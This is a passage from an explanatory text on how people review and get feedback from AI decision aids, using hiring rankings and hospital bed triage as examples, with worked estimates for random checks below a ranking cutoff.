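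Reviewers can also come to trust the AI too little. Those who see only referred cases find it wrong about a third of the time and may conclude that it is unreliable in general. If they later use it on ordinary cases, they may reject too much good advice. They need to know how accurate the AI is on the kind of case in front of them.

Workload also affects people's reliance on the system. If it refers 500 cases instead of 200 and staff still have 20 hours to review them, the time per case falls from 6 minutes to 2.4. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found signs that time pressure drew people's judgments closer to the AI's. A higher threshold could therefore send more cases to people while making each review less independent.

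### Feedback on options that were not chosen

With referral at a threshold of 0.70, no reviewer sees the 40 errors the AI makes among the 800 cases it decides alone. Rankings leave a similar gap in feedback, because the outcomes people observe depend on which options they chose.

In hiring, employers don't see how rejected candidates would have performed. Suppose an employer hires the 50 highest-ranked of 1,000 applicants and 40 do well. That 80% success rate doesn't show that the ranking helped, because if 80% of all the applicants would have done well, choosing at random would have worked just as well. The employer can check the scores and the order among the people it hired, but not whether it rejected better candidates.

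In the hospital, staff can't see how the patients who get urgent beds would have done on the ward. B gets a bed, and if B stays stable, either B's risk was lower than the system estimated or the extra care worked. C stays on the ward, so staff can see whether C deteriorates there. Outcomes from nights when no urgent beds were free would make a fairer test, because all five patients would have stayed on the ward.

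Random checks below the cutoff could supply some of the missing outcomes in hiring. Suppose the employer also hires ten people at random from the 50 ranked just below the cutoff and ten from the other 900. Seven of the first ten and two of the second ten do well. Each person hired from the 50 represents five applicants, and each person hired from the 900 represents 90, so

estimated good candidates below the cutoff = (7 × 5) + (2 × 90) = 215

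That is about 23% of the 950 applicants. Treating the 20 as one sample would give 9 out of 20, or 45%, which is too high because the checks deliberately favoured people near the cutoff. The estimate is still very uncertain, because two successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate between 3% and 56%. The 900 could therefore include as few as 23 good candidates or as many as 500. To narrow this range, the employer would need to combine results from many rounds of hiring, and 11 of the 20 extra hires in this round did not do well.

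An audit would cost less. Experienced recruiters could assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores, and interview the most promising people. This would reveal obvious mistakes, such as a qualification the system had misread. But it would not show how the rejected applicants would have performed in the job, and the recruiters may share the system's biases. Some schemes, such as the Swiss research funding scheme, already use a lottery to decide cases near the cutoff. Following up the winners would show how some options turned out that a strict ranking would have rejected.

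When outcomes arrive late, the organisation needs to have saved the original scores, their sources and the ranking, since these may have changed by then. Using a quicker measure in place of the real outcome is risky, as with the algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness.

Feedback on a fused score should also cover each source separately. If B stays stable on the ward, the physician can't tell whether the scan model was wrong, because one in five patients with a true risk of 0.80 stays stable. The hospital could instead collect past cases in which the scan score was much higher than the other two. If 45% of those patients deteriorated, the physician would have reason to discount the scan model when it disagrees with the others.

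Individual outcomes provide even less information about a close ranking. Suppose the true risks of B and C are 0.58 and 0.55, and their outcomes are independent. Out of 100 such pairs left on the ward, only B would deteriorate in about 26 and only C in about 23. In the other 51, both or neither would deteriorate, so those pairs provide no evidence about the order. The hospital would need roughly 2,000 pairs to have a 50% chance of distinguishing this difference from chance, so no physician could learn it from experience.

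These ways of giving feedback on fusion and ranking are proposals. The closest tested measure is displaying the AI's accuracy on similar cases, which condenses many past outcomes into one figure. For a ranked list, the display could show how often the higher-ranked of two patients with similarly close scores was the one who deteriorated. Behzad and colleagues tested their display on single predictions with known outcomes, so it is unknown whether such a figure would help a physician choose between B and C.
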